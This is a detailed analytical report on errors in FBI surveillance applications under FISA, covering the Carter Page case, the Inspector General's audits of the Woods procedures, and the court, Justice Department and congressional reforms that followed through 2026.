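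| 11 | Bruce Ohr, a Justice Department official, said that Steele's work was going to Clinton's campaign, that Simpson was paying him to talk to the press, and that he was "desperate" for Trump to lose. | The original footnote about Simpson's likely motive. | Omission |
| 12 | The FBI learned that someone linked to the Democratic Party had hired Simpson. | The same footnote, not updated. | Omission |
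| 13 | In April 2017 officials saw press reports of Steele's sworn statement that he had briefed journalists in 2016. | The FBI still did not believe that Steele had given the information directly to Yahoo News. | Misstatement |
| 14 | FBI reviewers found Steele's past criminal reporting "minimally corroborated". | "Corroborated and used in criminal proceedings", as before. | Omission |
| 15 | In late October 2016 Papadopoulos told an informant that the campaign had no part in the hacking of Democratic Party emails. | Nothing about this denial. The last two applications did mention denials he made in FBI interviews. | Omission |
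| 16 | In February 2017 Joseph Mifsud, who the FBI believed had passed the Russian offer to Papadopoulos, denied it. | The alleged offer, without Mifsud's denial. | Omission |
| 17 | The FBI had information that Page played no part in changing the Republican platform on Ukraine. | Page had helped to influence the change. | Omission |

Fourteen of the 17 errors are omissions (five of the first seven and nine of the other ten). The remaining three are misstatements, but they contain only two false claims because number 13 repeats number 4.

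The seventeen errors on the list cover about a dozen separate subjects, because several entries record a missed second chance to fix an earlier error (9 follows from 1, and 14 from 2), and 11 and 12 overlap. The errors also differ in importance. Evans thought the Yahoo News error mattered less than others because the court already knew that the article drew on Steele's research.

The judges also knew that Page denied the allegations, because the first application described his denials in two news articles and a letter to Comey. But anyone accused in the press would deny it in public. A judge could reasonably have given more weight to the omitted denials, which Page made in private to someone he did not know was reporting to the FBI.

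### A question that got the wrong answer

The first omission in the table is the most instructive because a lawyer asked about it. On 17 August 2016 another agency sent the Crossfire Hurricane team a memorandum about Page. The Inspector General does not name the agency, but *Page v. Comey* (Childs, 2025), relying on Page's complaint, identifies it as the CIA. According to the memorandum, the agency had approved Page as an operational contact, its term for an American with whom it may have operational dealings. In October 2010 Page told the agency about his meetings with a Russian intelligence officer.

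The FBI used Page's contacts with that same officer in 2007 and 2008 as evidence that he was a Russian agent. Those contacts look less suspicious if he later voluntarily described them to American intelligence.

On 28 September the Justice Department lawyer drafting the application asked in a margin comment whether Page had given information to the agency, as he claimed. The case agent replied the next day that the contact was "dated", went back to when Page lived in Moscow, and fell "outside scope". All of this was wrong, since Page first met the agency in April 2008, after he left Moscow, and his approval ran until 2013. The lawyer accepted the answer and left the subject out of the application.

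The agent told the investigators that he had probably seen the memorandum, but also that he might never have reviewed it. The file he compiled to support the application contained a record of a 2009 interview in which Page told the FBI that he was giving the agency information on an ongoing basis.

The memorandum would not have cleared Page. The agency's last contact with him was in July 2011, and the memorandum gave no sign that the agency knew about his contacts with a second Russian intelligence officer, which the FBI also relied on. The drafting lawyer and Evans both told the investigators that they would probably have disclosed Page's relationship with the agency anyway, and Evans said it was relevant to Page's loyalties.

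### "Corroborated and used in criminal proceedings"

The false claim about Steele's record began as a guess inside the FBI. On 23 September, the agent who handled Steele as a source wrote to the team that Steele was reliable and that "some" of his information had been corroborated "when possible". Six days later, the case agent gave the drafting lawyer a much stronger sentence, that the source's reporting "has been corroborated and used in criminal proceedings".

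The case agent had copied this phrase from an internal intelligence memorandum, which he believed analysts had vetted. He told the investigators that he had probably wanted the two documents to match. The analyst who put the phrase in the memorandum was thinking of the FBI's investigation of corruption in FIFA, world football's governing body, but had not looked at the FIFA case file. A supervisor admitted that the team had "speculated".

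Steele's part in the FIFA case was to suggest that the FBI talk to someone else, whose information helped start the investigation. He did not testify, and his information did not appear in any indictment, search warrant or other court filing. Evans thought a useful tip could fit the spirit of "used in criminal proceedings". James Baker, then the FBI's top lawyer, thought the phrase implied evidence in a trial or court filing, which is how a judge would probably read it.

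FBI rules required the handling agent to approve the description of Steele's past reporting, but nobody asked him to, and he first saw it when the Inspector General's staff interviewed him. The case agent said he did not know the rule because he had always handled the informants himself in his earlier FISA applications. The description stayed in the applications even after an FBI review in March 2017 found Steele's past criminal reporting "minimally corroborated".

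### How the errors survived three renewals

Each renewal gave the government a chance to correct its account. FBI policory required agents to re-verify old facts before repeating them, but the agents did not seem to know this. The case also passed to new people, who had to vouch for events they had not witnessed. The agent who helped draft the last two renewals joined after the FBI had filed the first one. He had read the January 2017 interview with the Primary Sub-source but did not yet understand all the details of the case, so he asked the original case agent to help check the facts. The original agent had led the interview, but he did not notice the conflict either.

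The Primary Sub-source described a single phone call of 10 to 15 minutes with someone they took to be Person 1, the supposed source for the "well-developed conspiracy". They recalled no mention of WikiLeaks and said the caller had described "nothing bad" in the campaign's communications with the Kremlin. In July 2016 they had told Steele only that they had heard Page would be meeting Sechin, but Steele had reported the meeting as fact.

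Several FBI staff suspected that the Primary Sub-source was playing down their own role. If they were right, it was misleading to describe the Sub-source as "truthful and cooperative", and if that description was accurate, central claims in Steele's reports were wrong. The government could not consistently ask the court to trust both the Sub-source's account and Steele's. Evans said that if his office had known about the conflict, it would at least have told the court and might have dropped the renewal.

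FBI staff also did not pass on new evidence to the lawyers because they judged it unimportant. Ohr, who had known Steele for years, met the FBI 13 times after it dropped Steele as a source because he had talked to the press. An FBI lawyer heard that Steele was "desperate" for Trump to lose, but regarded this as only Ohr's opinion. The original case agent thought the court already knew about the likely political bias in Steele's research.

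In June 2017, an agent who wanted to strengthen the last renewal application recalled hearing that Page had once told an informant about an "October surprise" involving emails. He searched a 163-page record of the conversation for that passage and sent the document to the drafting lawyer. The same record contained Page's statement that he had never met Manafort, but the agent did not know it was there, and the lawyer read only the part he needed.

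### The altered email

In spring 2017 Page told reporters that he had helped American intelligence agencies. The FBI supervisor who was going to swear to the last renewal wanted to know for certain whether this was true before signing. An FBI lawyer, Kevin Clinesmith, had the job of finding out.

On 15 June Clinesmith asked the other agency's liaison officer whether Page had been a source "in any capacity". The officer listed the documents that her agency had already sent the FBI and wrote that, as she recalled, Page "was or is" in the category her agency used for Americans who gave it information. Clinesmith, who did not read the documents, told investigators he had understood her to mean that Page had merely come up in a real source's reporting.

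He forwarded the liaison's unaltered reply to colleagues and, the next day, to the Justice Department lawyer drafting the application, who answered that there was "no need to carry it any further". But before sending it to the supervisor who would swear to the application, he inserted the words "not a source". The supervisor relied on the altered email and signed.

The Inspector General's staff discovered the change and reported Clinesmith to the Attorney General and the FBI director. In August 2020 he pleaded guilty to making a false statement, and in January 2021 a judge sentenced him to a year's probation. The judge thought Clinesmith had probably believed what he wrote about Page.

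The forgery explains why the supervisor signed, but it only partly explains the omission. By then the FBI had already left the relationship out of three applications without any forged document, and the drafting lawyer had the unaltered reply, which listed the records to check.

### The Justice Department changes its position

In July 2018 the Justice Department wrote to the court under Rule 13 to correct the record. It disclosed Papadopoulos's denials, Ohr's information and Steele's contacts with the press, but maintained that the applications still established probable cause. It cited the FBI's interview with the "truthful and cooperative" Primary Sub-source as evidence that Steele was reliable. The department's lawyers had not been told what that person said, so their letter repeated one of the most serious errors. The court had not formally responded by October 2019.

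In January 2020, after the Inspector General published his findings, the court disclosed that the Justice Department now believed at least the April and June 2017 applications had lacked enough evidence to establish probable cause. The department took no position on the first two orders, but agreed to sequester what the FBI had collected under all four.

This concession is stronger evidence of materiality than any count of errors, because the department had a clear interest in defending its own applications. It also shows why the first two orders are harder to judge. The FBI had interviewed the Primary Sub-source by April 2017, but in October 2016 it had not. Horowitz declined to speculate about whether correcting the errors would have changed the outcome. In *Brief for the United States*, Sauer (2026) told the Supreme Court that the Inspector General had concluded that the warrants lacked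 probable cause, but Horowitz had avoided that legal judgment.

### Bias, carelessness or belief

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek surveillance of Page, or that the case agents who helped prepare the applications had committed intentional misconduct. But it said it had not received satisfactory explanations for the errors. The agents mostly said that they did not remember, had overlooked something or had not thought it important.

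The finding on bias is narrow because, if the reasons given for a decision were reasonable and within policy, the investigators would not infer an improper motive without documents or testimony showing one. People rarely write down such motives, though Peter Strzok, a senior official on the investigation, had exchanged messages hostile to Trump with Lisa Page, an FBI lawyer who is not related to Carter Page. But Strzok did not make the main decisions alone, and the case agents supplied the facts for the applications.

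All seventeen errors made the case against Page look stronger, which random carelessness would not produce. The agents' explanations suggest how this could have happened without a plot. They had reasons for discounting each unwelcome fact. They thought Papadopoulos's denial sounded rehearsed, Page could have been Manafort's go-between without ever meeting him, and the Primary Sub-source was holding something back. Any of these could have been true, and the agents could have given the judge both the facts and their reasons for discounting them. Instead they acted as if their doubts had settled the matter and did not pass the facts on.

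There is also some evidence of disorganization. Page's remark about an "October surprise" helped the FBI's case, but an agent did not add it until the last renewal, ten months after the FBI recorded it. Someone trying to deceive the court would have used it right away.

John Durham, a special counsel whom the Justice Department appointed to examine the investigation's origins, was harsher in his May 2023 report. Horowitz had found that the FBI had enough information to open Crossfire Hurricane, given the low standard for doing so. Durham thought the FBI had opened a full investigation on raw, uncorroborated intelligence. He also wrote that FBI staff had kept seeking renewals while acknowledging that they did not genuinely believe there was probable cause that Page was knowingly working for a foreign power. If so, some of them withheld their own doubts from the court as well as the evidence.

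Durham had powers to compel testimony that Horowitz lacked, but his work led to only one conviction, Clinesmith's. Juries acquitted the two other people he charged, including Igor Danchenko, the Primary Sub-source. Neither was one of the agents who prepared the applications. Durham, too, attributed much of the failure to confirmation bias, so his account of motive is closer to the "belief" explanation than his tone suggests.

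Others thought Horowitz had been unfair to the FBI. Marcy Wheeler, who writes the blog emptywheel, argued in December 2019 that his report failed the standard it applied to the bureau. The text partly supports her. The summary says that Page was an operational contact until 2013, but omits that the last contact was in 2011 and that the agency gave no sign of knowing about the second Russian officer. It also says that nobody told the Office of Intelligence about the first seven errors before the last application, but according to the detailed chapters, the drafting lawyer received Steele's description of Person 1 before the first application and the record of Page's October denials before the second.

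The Inspector General also had to correct the report twice that month. One passage had said that all three renewals left out what the Primary Sub-source told the FBI in January 2017, but the first renewal had gone to the court before that interview. Horowitz made the same mistake in his Senate testimony. These errors do not undermine the main findings, which rest on emails and dated records. But they all made the FBI look worse, even though the Inspector General's staff had over a year and a million documents.

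### Page's lawsuits

Page learned of the surveillance from a *Washington Post* article on 11 April 2017. In November 2020 he sued the government, Comey, Clinesmith and other officials for $75 million.

Federal trial judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed Carter Page's lawsuit in September 2022, although she called the allegations "troubling". FISA lets victims sue people who engage in unlawful surveillance, but Friedrich held that officers who write a misleading application have not themselves carried out the surveillance, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Page v. Comey*.

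The appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2025 for a different reason, though one judge would have let part of the case go forward. Childs wrote for the majority that Page had sued too late, because the article had put him on notice and he had three years from then to sue. The Inspector General's findings, which gave Page most of his evidence, had appeared only four months before that deadline. Page's lawyers argued in their *Petitioner Reply Brief* (2026) that this creates a "Catch-22" in which a target has to sue on mere suspicion, when a court is likely to dismiss the claim as speculative.

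In April 2026 the government settled Page's claims against it for $1.25 million, but the settlement did not cover his claims against individual officials, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court declines ex-Trump campaign aide Carter Page's effort to revive lawsuit*. On 15 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear his case against those officials, so the suit ended without a trial. Under Friedrich's reading of the law, even a target who learns of the surveillance and sues in time cannot recover damages under FISA from the people who wrote the application.

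### What one exceptional case can prove

The Page case shows that an application with serious omissions can pass every layer of review, including review by senior officials who know it is sensitive. Approval by four judges is also weaker evidence than it seems. Each later application repeated errors from the one before it, so the later approvals did little to test the first.

The investigation cannot show how often applications mislead the surveillance court. Congress and the public took an interest in the Page applications because of the politics, and Inspector General Michael Horowitz did not choose them as a representative sample of the thousands of others. He was "deeply concerned" that three hand-picked teams had made such basic errors on a case they expected others to scrutinize. One could infer that ordinary applications, which get less attention, are worse.

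But the case was unusual in ways that could also have caused errors. FBI headquarters ran it instead of a field office, and the case agent, frustrated by the pace, asked Strzok to help speed up the application. The application depended on a source whom another agent handled and whose client had a political purpose. An ordinary application about a long-watched suspect, by an agent who knows the informants, might avoid several of the errors in the table.

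Investigators found most of the seventeen errors only because they read far beyond the papers that the FBI had gathered to support its statements. On the day Horowitz published his findings, he opened an audit of other FISA applications, but the audit started with the same kind of supporting papers.

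## Audits of ordinary FBI applications and the Woods procedures

An FBI agent compiles a Woods File of supporting papers for each FISA application. The FBI adopted the Woods procedures after an earlier scandal involving the FISA court.

### Errors in 75 applications

In September 2000 the Justice Department admitted to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that about 75 applications related to major terrorist attacks contained misstatements and omissions of material facts. Most of the errors concerned "the wall", a barrier meant to keep criminal investigators from freely reading what FISA surveillance produced. The court had approved many applications on the understanding that this barrier was in place. A FISA order is in some ways easier to get than an ordinary criminal wiretap, and the court wanted to be sure that prosecutors were not using FISA as a shortcut.

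According to DOJ OIG's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information*, about 100 applications in 2000 and 2001 were faulty. Most of the applications about one terrorist group stated that the FBI's New York office had separate teams for the criminal and intelligence investigations, but the agents worked on each other's cases. *In re All Matters Submitted to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court*, by presiding judge Lamberth (2002), describes other errors. The FBI director had wrongly certified that a target was not under criminal investigation, and agents had failed to mention an earlier relationship between the FBI and a target.

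The surveillance court's judges held a special meeting in November 2000 about errors in FBI applications. The Justice Department explained what had gone wrong but not why, and the court barred one FBI agent from swearing to applications. In 2003 the department's internal ethics office concluded that nobody had committed misconduct. It blamed most of the errors on the process, in which agents and lawyers had no formal training and no rules about what an application must contain.

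*Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Procedures to Ensure Accuracy* (Woods, 2001) set out the FBI's new rules for keeping surveillance applications accurate, which became known as the Woods procedures. Woods, writing on behalf of the FBI's National Security Law Unit, pointed out that the headquarters supervisor who swore to an application often had to describe investigations he knew nothing about. The supervisor relied on the field office, and the Attorney General and the court relied on the supervisor.

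Woods wanted applications to be accurate about the facts supporting probable cause, any related criminal investigation, and any past or present relationship between the target and the FBI. The errors in 2000 concerned the last two. Before each application, the field office had to search the FBI's case system for the target's name and its spelling variants, as well as its own informant files. The case agent then checked the draft for accuracy, and headquarters had to either remove any statement it could not verify or hold back the application.

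The rules closely matched the errors that had prompted them, so they could miss other kinds. For example, a search of the FBI's informant files would not have revealed Carter Page's relationship with another agency.

The core of the procedures is now the requirement for a document behind every statement, which Woods did not ask for. An FBI message of 2 February 2006, quoted in emptywheel's *The Revelations about FISA Bureaucracy in FBI's FISA Fix Filing* (2020), "reminded" agents to keep a file supporting each factual assertion, so the practice may be older than the message.

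### What an agent has to do

By the time of the audit, FBI policy called for the Woods File to contain the results of required database searches as well as supporting documents. The supporting documents had to be the "most authoritative documents" available. An original interview record, for instance, is more authoritative than a later memo summarizing it. The agent then signed a form confirming that each statement was accurate and had support in the file.

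The agent's supervisor reviewed the file and signed the same form. When facts were too secret for the field office to hold documents about them, a program manager at headquarters verified them under penalty of perjury. At each renewal, the agent had to recheck the old statements as well as verify the new ones.

When an application relied on an informant, the judge needed to know how far to trust that person. The informant's handling agent or another authorized official, such as the handler's supervisor, therefore had to confirm that the application described the informant's background and reliability correctly. The Woods File had to contain that confirmation.

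When an application repeats what an informant said, the file has to show only that it does so correctly, not that the information is true. In one error from the audit, an application attributed a source's information to a member of the target's family, but the file showed only that the source had given the information to the FBI. Reviewers objected to the unsupported mention of the family member.

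### Twenty-nine applications

In January 2020 the government assured the court in its *Response to the Court's Order Dated December 17, 2019* (Department of Justice, 2020) that its policies provided "grounds to rely on the accuracy and completeness" of the FBI's submissions. Less than three months later, Horowitz wrote in *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2020) that he did not have confidence that the FBI was following the Woods procedures.

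His auditors visited eight field offices of different sizes. These offices had submitted more than 700 applications to surveil or search US persons between October 2014 and September 2019, and the auditors picked 29 of them. The sample had roughly the same proportion of terrorism and espionage cases as the FBI's applications overall. The auditors tried to trace each statement in an application to documents in its Woods File. Where they could, they discussed the problems they found with the agent or supervisor responsible, who generally did not dispute them.

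For four of the 29 applications, the FBI could not find the original file, and in three of these cases it did not know whether one had ever existed. The other 25 applications all contained statements that the documents in their files contradicted, did not clearly confirm, or did not support at all. The auditors counted about 20 such issues per application on average, with totals ranging from fewer than five to about 65.

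About half the applications contained information from informants, and many of these lacked the handler's confirmation. Sometimes the agent preparing the application was also the handler, so the omission probably did little harm. Renewals were more worrying, because several agents told the auditors that they checked only the new statements, having checked the old ones the first time. In one case, errors in the first application were repeated in every renewal, as they had been with Page.

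The auditors could not tell whether supervisors had compared the statements with the documents, because a signature was usually the only record a supervisor left. But the supervisors had signed for files with hundreds of problems that an outsider could find, which suggests that many of them had not looked closely.

### The errors reported to the court

The auditors' count of issues was preliminary, and a missing document does not prove that a statement is wrong. On 3 April 2020 the surveillance court ordered the government to work out which problems were real and whether any were material. Lawyers in the eight field offices reviewed all 29 applications, this time looking for support anywhere in the FBI's records. In its June 2020 filing on the first 14 applications, the Department of Justice reported that it had often found the missing support elsewhere.

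By October 2020 the department had reported 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. The auditors' notes had pointed to 162 of them, and the field office lawyers found the rest. In another 209 places (the matching number is a coincidence), the Woods File lacked adequate support but the FBI later found it. About a third of the roughly 500 issues the auditors had noted involved errors that the department reported, so the auditors had been right about gaps in the files more often than about errors in the applications.

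The department judged four of the 209 errors material and sorted the other 205 into the categories below. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General published an example of each.

| Kind of error | Number | What an application stated | What the FBI's documents showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from the source document | 93 | The target was returning from the country whose spying concerned the FBI. | The target was returning from a country on a different continent. |
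| Wrong date | 42 | A review of records took place in November 2015. | It took place in July 2015. |
| Typographical error | 38 | The target wrote "will be ready". | The target wrote "I'll be ready". |
| Unsupported fact | 17 | A source got information from the target's family member. | The source gave the FBI the information. |
| Wrong source of information | 15 | Information came from a review of public social media. | It came from a human source. |

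The "I'll be ready" error is minor, but 125 of the 205 errors were neither wrong dates nor typographical errors, and some of the examples look more serious than the label "non-material" suggests. In a spying case, a judge would notice a trip to the suspect country, and would want to know whether a claim came from a public post, which anyone can look up, or from an informant who might be lying. The department may have had good reasons for the label, since an application can contain much other evidence, but the public can't check those reasons without seeing the applications.

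### The four material errors

The four errors that the department judged material were in three applications about different targets:

- The FBI told the court that a target had expressed support for an organization. Its evidence indicated that the target had made the remarks to provoke a reaction from law enforcement officers.
- The FBI described a target as supporting a particular group, when the evidence showed support for a cause.
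- The FBI stated that a target was using a financial account as of a certain date. Some of its evidence was several years older than that, and the documents did not make clear when anyone had last confirmed the use.
- The application relied on two informants but included the required statement about reliability for only one.

The first error is more troubling, because the application could have been accurate word for word and still have misled the judge about what the target meant. The second could also matter a great deal, because the judge has to decide whether the target is an agent of a foreign power, and many people share a cause with a group they have nothing to do with.

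That error and the missing reliability statement are both omissions, which the Woods procedures are worst at catching. When the auditors asked about one of the omissions that the department's lawyers later judged material, the field office replied that the issue was "subjective" and "not material to probable cause". The lawyers also overruled the field offices in about 30 cases where FBI staff had insisted that something was not an error.

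### Missing files

In March 2020 the FBI's top lawyer ordered every field office to find the Woods File for each application since January 2015. Offices that could not find one had to rebuild it. From the offices' replies, the Inspector General found that at least 183 of about 7,146 files had been missing or incomplete, including the four from the sample.

Woods files were missing or incomplete for mundane reasons. FBI policy required agents to create the files but not to keep them, and some disappeared when an agent moved to another office or a case closed. Some agents used a single file for a series of renewals and removed documents whenever a statement dropped out of the latest application, so the file no longer supported that statement in the earlier applications.

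In November 2020 the government told the court that the FBI had accounted for all of its Woods Files. The government counted a file as accounted for even if an office had only just put it together. The court had asked for this information because it was worried about incomplete accounts. The answer was accurate, but the government did not report how many offices had only just put files together, which was the number the court most needed.

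About 2.6 percent of the files in the inventory were missing or incomplete, while 4 of the 29 in the auditors' sample (14 percent) were missing altogether. If the sample had been random and the true rate 2.6 percent, the chance of finding four or more missing files would be below one in a hundred. The sample was not random, and files may go missing in clusters, for example when one agent leaves. But the 2.6 percent comes from offices reporting on their own record-keeping, and the Inspector General called the count a minimum.

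### Reviews that found errors and changed little

The FBI and the Justice Department already used accuracy reviews to catch these problems. In these reviews, a lawyer checks the statements in a court-approved application against the evidence. The chief lawyer in each FBI field office had to review at least one application a year, and the department's Office of Intelligence reviewed at least one from each of 25 to 30 offices.

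Horowitz obtained 34 reports of such reviews from the eight offices, covering 42 applications. The reviewers had found about 390 issues in 39 of the applications, or roughly nine per application reviewed. His own auditors found about twice as many per application, probably in part because they looked only at the Woods File. The accuracy reviewers gave the field office advance notice and accepted any evidence it gathered in the meantime. This is a sensible way to check whether a statement has support, but it cannot show whether the agent had that support when signing the form. Until the FBI changed the rules, the field office lawyers could also choose which applications to review.

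FBI headquarters used the field office reports mainly to confirm that the offices had done their reviews. It did not send them to the Office of Intelligence, which was supposed to decide whether errors were material. The Office of Intelligence wrote summaries of the trends in its own reviews, but the last three came out between 16 months and two years after the period they covered, and they did not explain why the errors kept happening.

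The earlier reviewers judged none of the 390 issues material. In the 29 applications that the court had asked about, the department judged four of 209 errors material. At that rate, one would expect about seven of the 390 to be material. The counts are not quite comparable, since some of the 390 might have turned out not to be errors, but it seems unlikely that the earlier reviewers applied the same standard.

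### Sloppiness or a warning

The Justice Department concluded that none of the 209 errors, including the four deemed material, undermined probable cause. A fact is material if it could influence the judge, but the order still stands if the remaining evidence is enough. In summer 2020 the FBI stressed in press statements that the errors included misspelled words and slight date inaccuracies, and the head of the National Security Division said he was pleased with the result.

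Both said there were only two material errors. In October the department reported two more to the court. emptywheel's *The Two New Material Errors Are the News from the IG Report* (2021) complains that the department never published that filing, so the reassuring statements went uncorrected until the Inspector General's audit came out a year later.

The Inspector General thought these statements "appeared to display a tolerance for error". He accepted that the court had asked about materiality, but worried that agents would conclude that most mistakes did not matter. Some already thought so, and one field office complained that the FBI was diverting effort into "picture perfect Woods binders" that documented every trivial fact. The FBI and the National Security Division rejected the criticism of their statements but agreed to all ten of the audit's recommendations.

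Outside readers divided along similar lines. Orpett and Wittes (2021), in *The FBI's FISA Mess*, argued that the errors were mostly technical and that the audit gave no reason to think the FBI regularly misled the court. Wittes had feared something much worse after the March 2020 memorandum. Their conclusion is fair as a description of what the auditors found, and the Inspector General never claimed otherwise. (They understate the problem of missing files, giving the share as .03 percent when 183 out of 7,000 is about 2.6 percent.)

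But they rely on the finding that there was still probable cause, which they describe as the result of a court-ordered evaluation. The court did order it, but lawyers from the department that had filed the applications carried it out. Those lawyers looked mainly for evidence supporting what the applications stated. If an agent had left out a fact that pointed to the target's innocence, this kind of review would not normally have found it, and the remaining evidence would have seemed sufficient.

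This is why emptywheel has some sympathy for the field office that complained about binders. She argues that the Woods File was "pretty much useless" for finding the real errors in the Page applications, most of which were omissions. She had noted in *Cross Filings NSD Figures Out How Woods Procedures Are Supposed to Work* (2020) that Page's application had fewer Woods violations than the 29 audited applications had on average. The comparison is rough, since different teams reviewed the two sets for different purposes. If it is even approximately right, though, the number of errors in a Woods File is a poor guide to whether an application misled the judge, because the one application known to be badly misleading would have looked better than average.

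The Woods procedures do have some use. Christopher Steele's handler told the Inspector General that he would have objected to the application's description of Steele's past reporting if the FBI had shown it to him, as its procedures required. That rule works better than the others because a handler may know things that aren't in the file. Matching sentences to documents also catches some distortions, as it did when an application misstated which continent a target was returning from.

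### What the numbers can support

The department reported an average of about seven errors per application across the 29. The FBI counted about 2,651 factual statements and 64 errors in the first 14 applications, so about 2.4 percent of the statements were wrong. If the other 15 were of similar length, the rate for the whole sample was a little under 4 percent. These rates look low, but judges approve applications as a whole, and three of the 29, or about 10 percent, had at least one material error.

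The 10 percent rate of material errors cannot be applied to all 3,399 applications concerning US persons that the FBI made in those five years. The auditors chose applications by judgment to get broad exposure to the issues they were reviewing, and the Inspector General warned that the results could not be projected. The auditors might have favored complicated cases, which have more facts to get wrong, or the eight offices might have been better or worse than the other 48. Even a random sample of 29 would have been too small for a precise estimate, since three out of 29 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2 to 27 percent.

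The finding that every surviving file had problems is more reliable. In a random sample, 25 out of 25 would imply that at least about 89 percent of all files had them. Only a strange selection method would produce that result if most files were clean, and accuracy reviewers from the FBI and the Justice Department found issues in 39 of 42 applications, only one of which was in the auditors' sample. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that deficient Woods Files were normal in those eight offices, though it is much less clear how often the deficiencies hid something important.

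The pandemic also cut the audit short. The auditors had planned to examine more applications and study renewals in depth, but they could not travel or easily work with classified papers, so their findings on renewals are based on two files and conversations with agents. This gap matters because long-running surveillance consists mostly of renewals, and the Page case had shown how errors can persist through them.

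The main problem was that the auditors did not look for omitted facts, and a larger sample would not have solved it. They compared the applications with the Woods Files, and the agent who decides what to leave out of an application also decides what goes into its file. Evidence in the target's favor would normally be elsewhere in the case file, which the auditors did not search. They also made no judgments about materiality. Their audit therefore measured fairly well how carefully agents documented what they told the court, but it provided almost no information about what they failed to tell it. Finding omissions required reading the case files, which Justice Department lawyers began doing for a sample of applications in May 2020.

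## What the reforms since 2019 have and have not shown

Several changes followed the Inspector General's report on the Carter Page applications, including the completeness reviews that began in May 2020. On 17 December 2019, eight days after the report was published, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) ordered the government to explain how it would make the facts in FBI applications accurate and complete. Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, had already announced more than forty corrective actions, including new request forms, checklists and training.

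### What changed, and who changed it

In January 2020 the court appointed David Kris, a former head of the Justice Department's National Security Division, as an outside adviser (amicus) to assess the FBI's plan. Kris advised that the plan pointed in the right direction but did not go far enough. He wanted the agent who ran an investigation to swear to the facts, instead of a headquarters supervisor who knew them second-hand. He also wanted the Justice Department to widen its checks of applications and look for missing facts as well as unsupported ones.

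Some Republicans objected to the choice of Kris. In 2018, after the government released the Page applications with parts blacked out, he had written that they undercut Republican complaints about them. Kris knew FISA law as well as almost anyone, but he could not have learned from the text that it left out Page's private denials and his relationship with another agency.

In March 2020 Judge James Boasberg, then the FISA court's presiding judge, barred staff under disciplinary or criminal review over their FISA work from helping with applications. He also required the officials behind each application to state that, to the best of their knowledge, it fairly reflected all information that might cast doubt on it.

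| Change | Who made it | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| New request forms, checklists and training (from December 2019) | FBI | Omissions, if the agent recognizes the fact as unfavorable |
| Statement that the application reflects all information that might cast doubt on it (March 2020) | FISC | Omissions that the signers know about |
| Completeness reviews of a sample of applications (May 2020) | Justice Department | Omissions, if the missing fact is in the case file |
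| Unannounced accuracy reviews | Justice Department | Misstatements, and gaps in a Woods File that an office would otherwise fill first |
| Office of Internal Auditing (2020) | Attorney General | Misstatements and omissions in the applications it audits |
| Field agents swear to the facts (July 2021) | FBI | Errors that a distant supervisor would not notice |
| Disclosure rules for political and press material (2024) | Congress | Missing facts about who paid for or published a claim |

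Requiring field agents to swear to applications dealt with a weakness that Woods described in 2001. But the agent who knows a case best is also likely to believe in it most. The agents in the Page case had reasons for discounting the denials they left out, so some might have sworn to the application in good faith.

The completeness reviews and the internal audits are the only reforms in which someone other than the investigators looks for what an application left out. No change in the table targets system misdescriptions.

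### Have applications improved?

Showing whether the reforms reduced errors would require error rates from before and after them. The Justice Department's recheck of 29 applications provides a rough baseline for misstatements. There is no comparable figure for omissions, because the department's lawyers began searching case files for them only in 2020.

The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing finished an audit of the accuracy of FISA applications in March 2024 and another of their completeness in February 2025, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025). The review gives the dates of the audits but not their results.

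Even with the results, it would be hard to credit any one reform with an improvement, because the FBI changed its forms, training, reviews and oath within about two years. The omission rate could also fall either because agents who expect a lawyer to read the case file put more of the unfavorable facts into the application, or because they put fewer of them into the file.

### The internal auditors

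In August 2020, Attorney General William Barr ordered the FBI to create the Office of Internal Auditing, led by an assistant director, to routinely audit FISA applications for accuracy and completeness, along with other national security work. The office never filled all its posts. In January 2025, its national security unit had three FBI employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacancies. A government hiring freeze that month held up candidates who were waiting for background checks.

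In March 2025 the FBI told the staff that the office would become part of its Inspection Division and would no longer have an assistant director. The assistant director resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over. The Inspector General's office recorded no reason for the reorganization, which still awaited the Justice Department's approval in October 2025.

The office was still operating at that point. The auditors said their mission had not changed, and they were checking compliance with the Woods procedures in applications about US persons. But they now reported to a lower-ranking manager, and the unit was about to lose half its workforce because its contract ended in 2026.

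### The 2024 act and the amici

In April 2024 Congress passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which added to FISA a certification about unfavorable facts much like the one Boasberg had required. The act also restricts the use of material from political organizations and news reports unless the application identifies where it came from. It requires the court to have a lawyer analyze the weaknesses of applications that target US persons, as its staff lawyers already did.

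The restriction on political and press material is plainly a response to Christopher Steele's reports and the Yahoo News article. Like the original Woods procedures, it closely addresses the last scandal but may not cover the next one. The certification is broader, but it covers only what the person swearing to it knows. Both are in a part of FISA that did not expire in June 2026, so they still apply to individual wiretaps.

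The act also made it normal for the court to appoint an amicus in its yearly review of section 702. In 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court appointed two, Amy Jeffress and Winston Kirby Mayo, four days after the government filed its request. The amici filed their brief on 11 February, and the law gave the court until 18 March to rule.

The court mainly asked the amici how broadly a new definition of foreign intelligence, which covers the international drug trade, could be read. In a separate case with the same amici, the court ruled on 20 February that the government's procedures for a new drug-focused certification did not meet the requirements of FISA and the Fourth Amendment. In the yearly review, the amici accepted that the court's earlier decisions supported approval, and the court approved the procedures.

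This kind of argument helps a judge with a question of law, but it is less likely to reveal how an agency's software behaves, because amici work mainly from papers the government files. Four days before their brief, the Justice Department notified the court that an FBI search tool had been operating outside the rules, a problem the department's own lawyers had found.

### Fewer searches and fewer violations

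The tool belonged to the FBI's system for searching section 702 data. The fullest before-and-after figures since 2019 cover these searches, though they do not measure the accuracy of applications. An agent may search for a name, phone number or email address only if the purpose is to find foreign intelligence. The search must be reasonably tailored to that purpose and based on specific facts. In 2018 the court held that the FBI had broken these rules so often that its procedures, as its staff applied them, violated section 702 and the Fourth Amendment.

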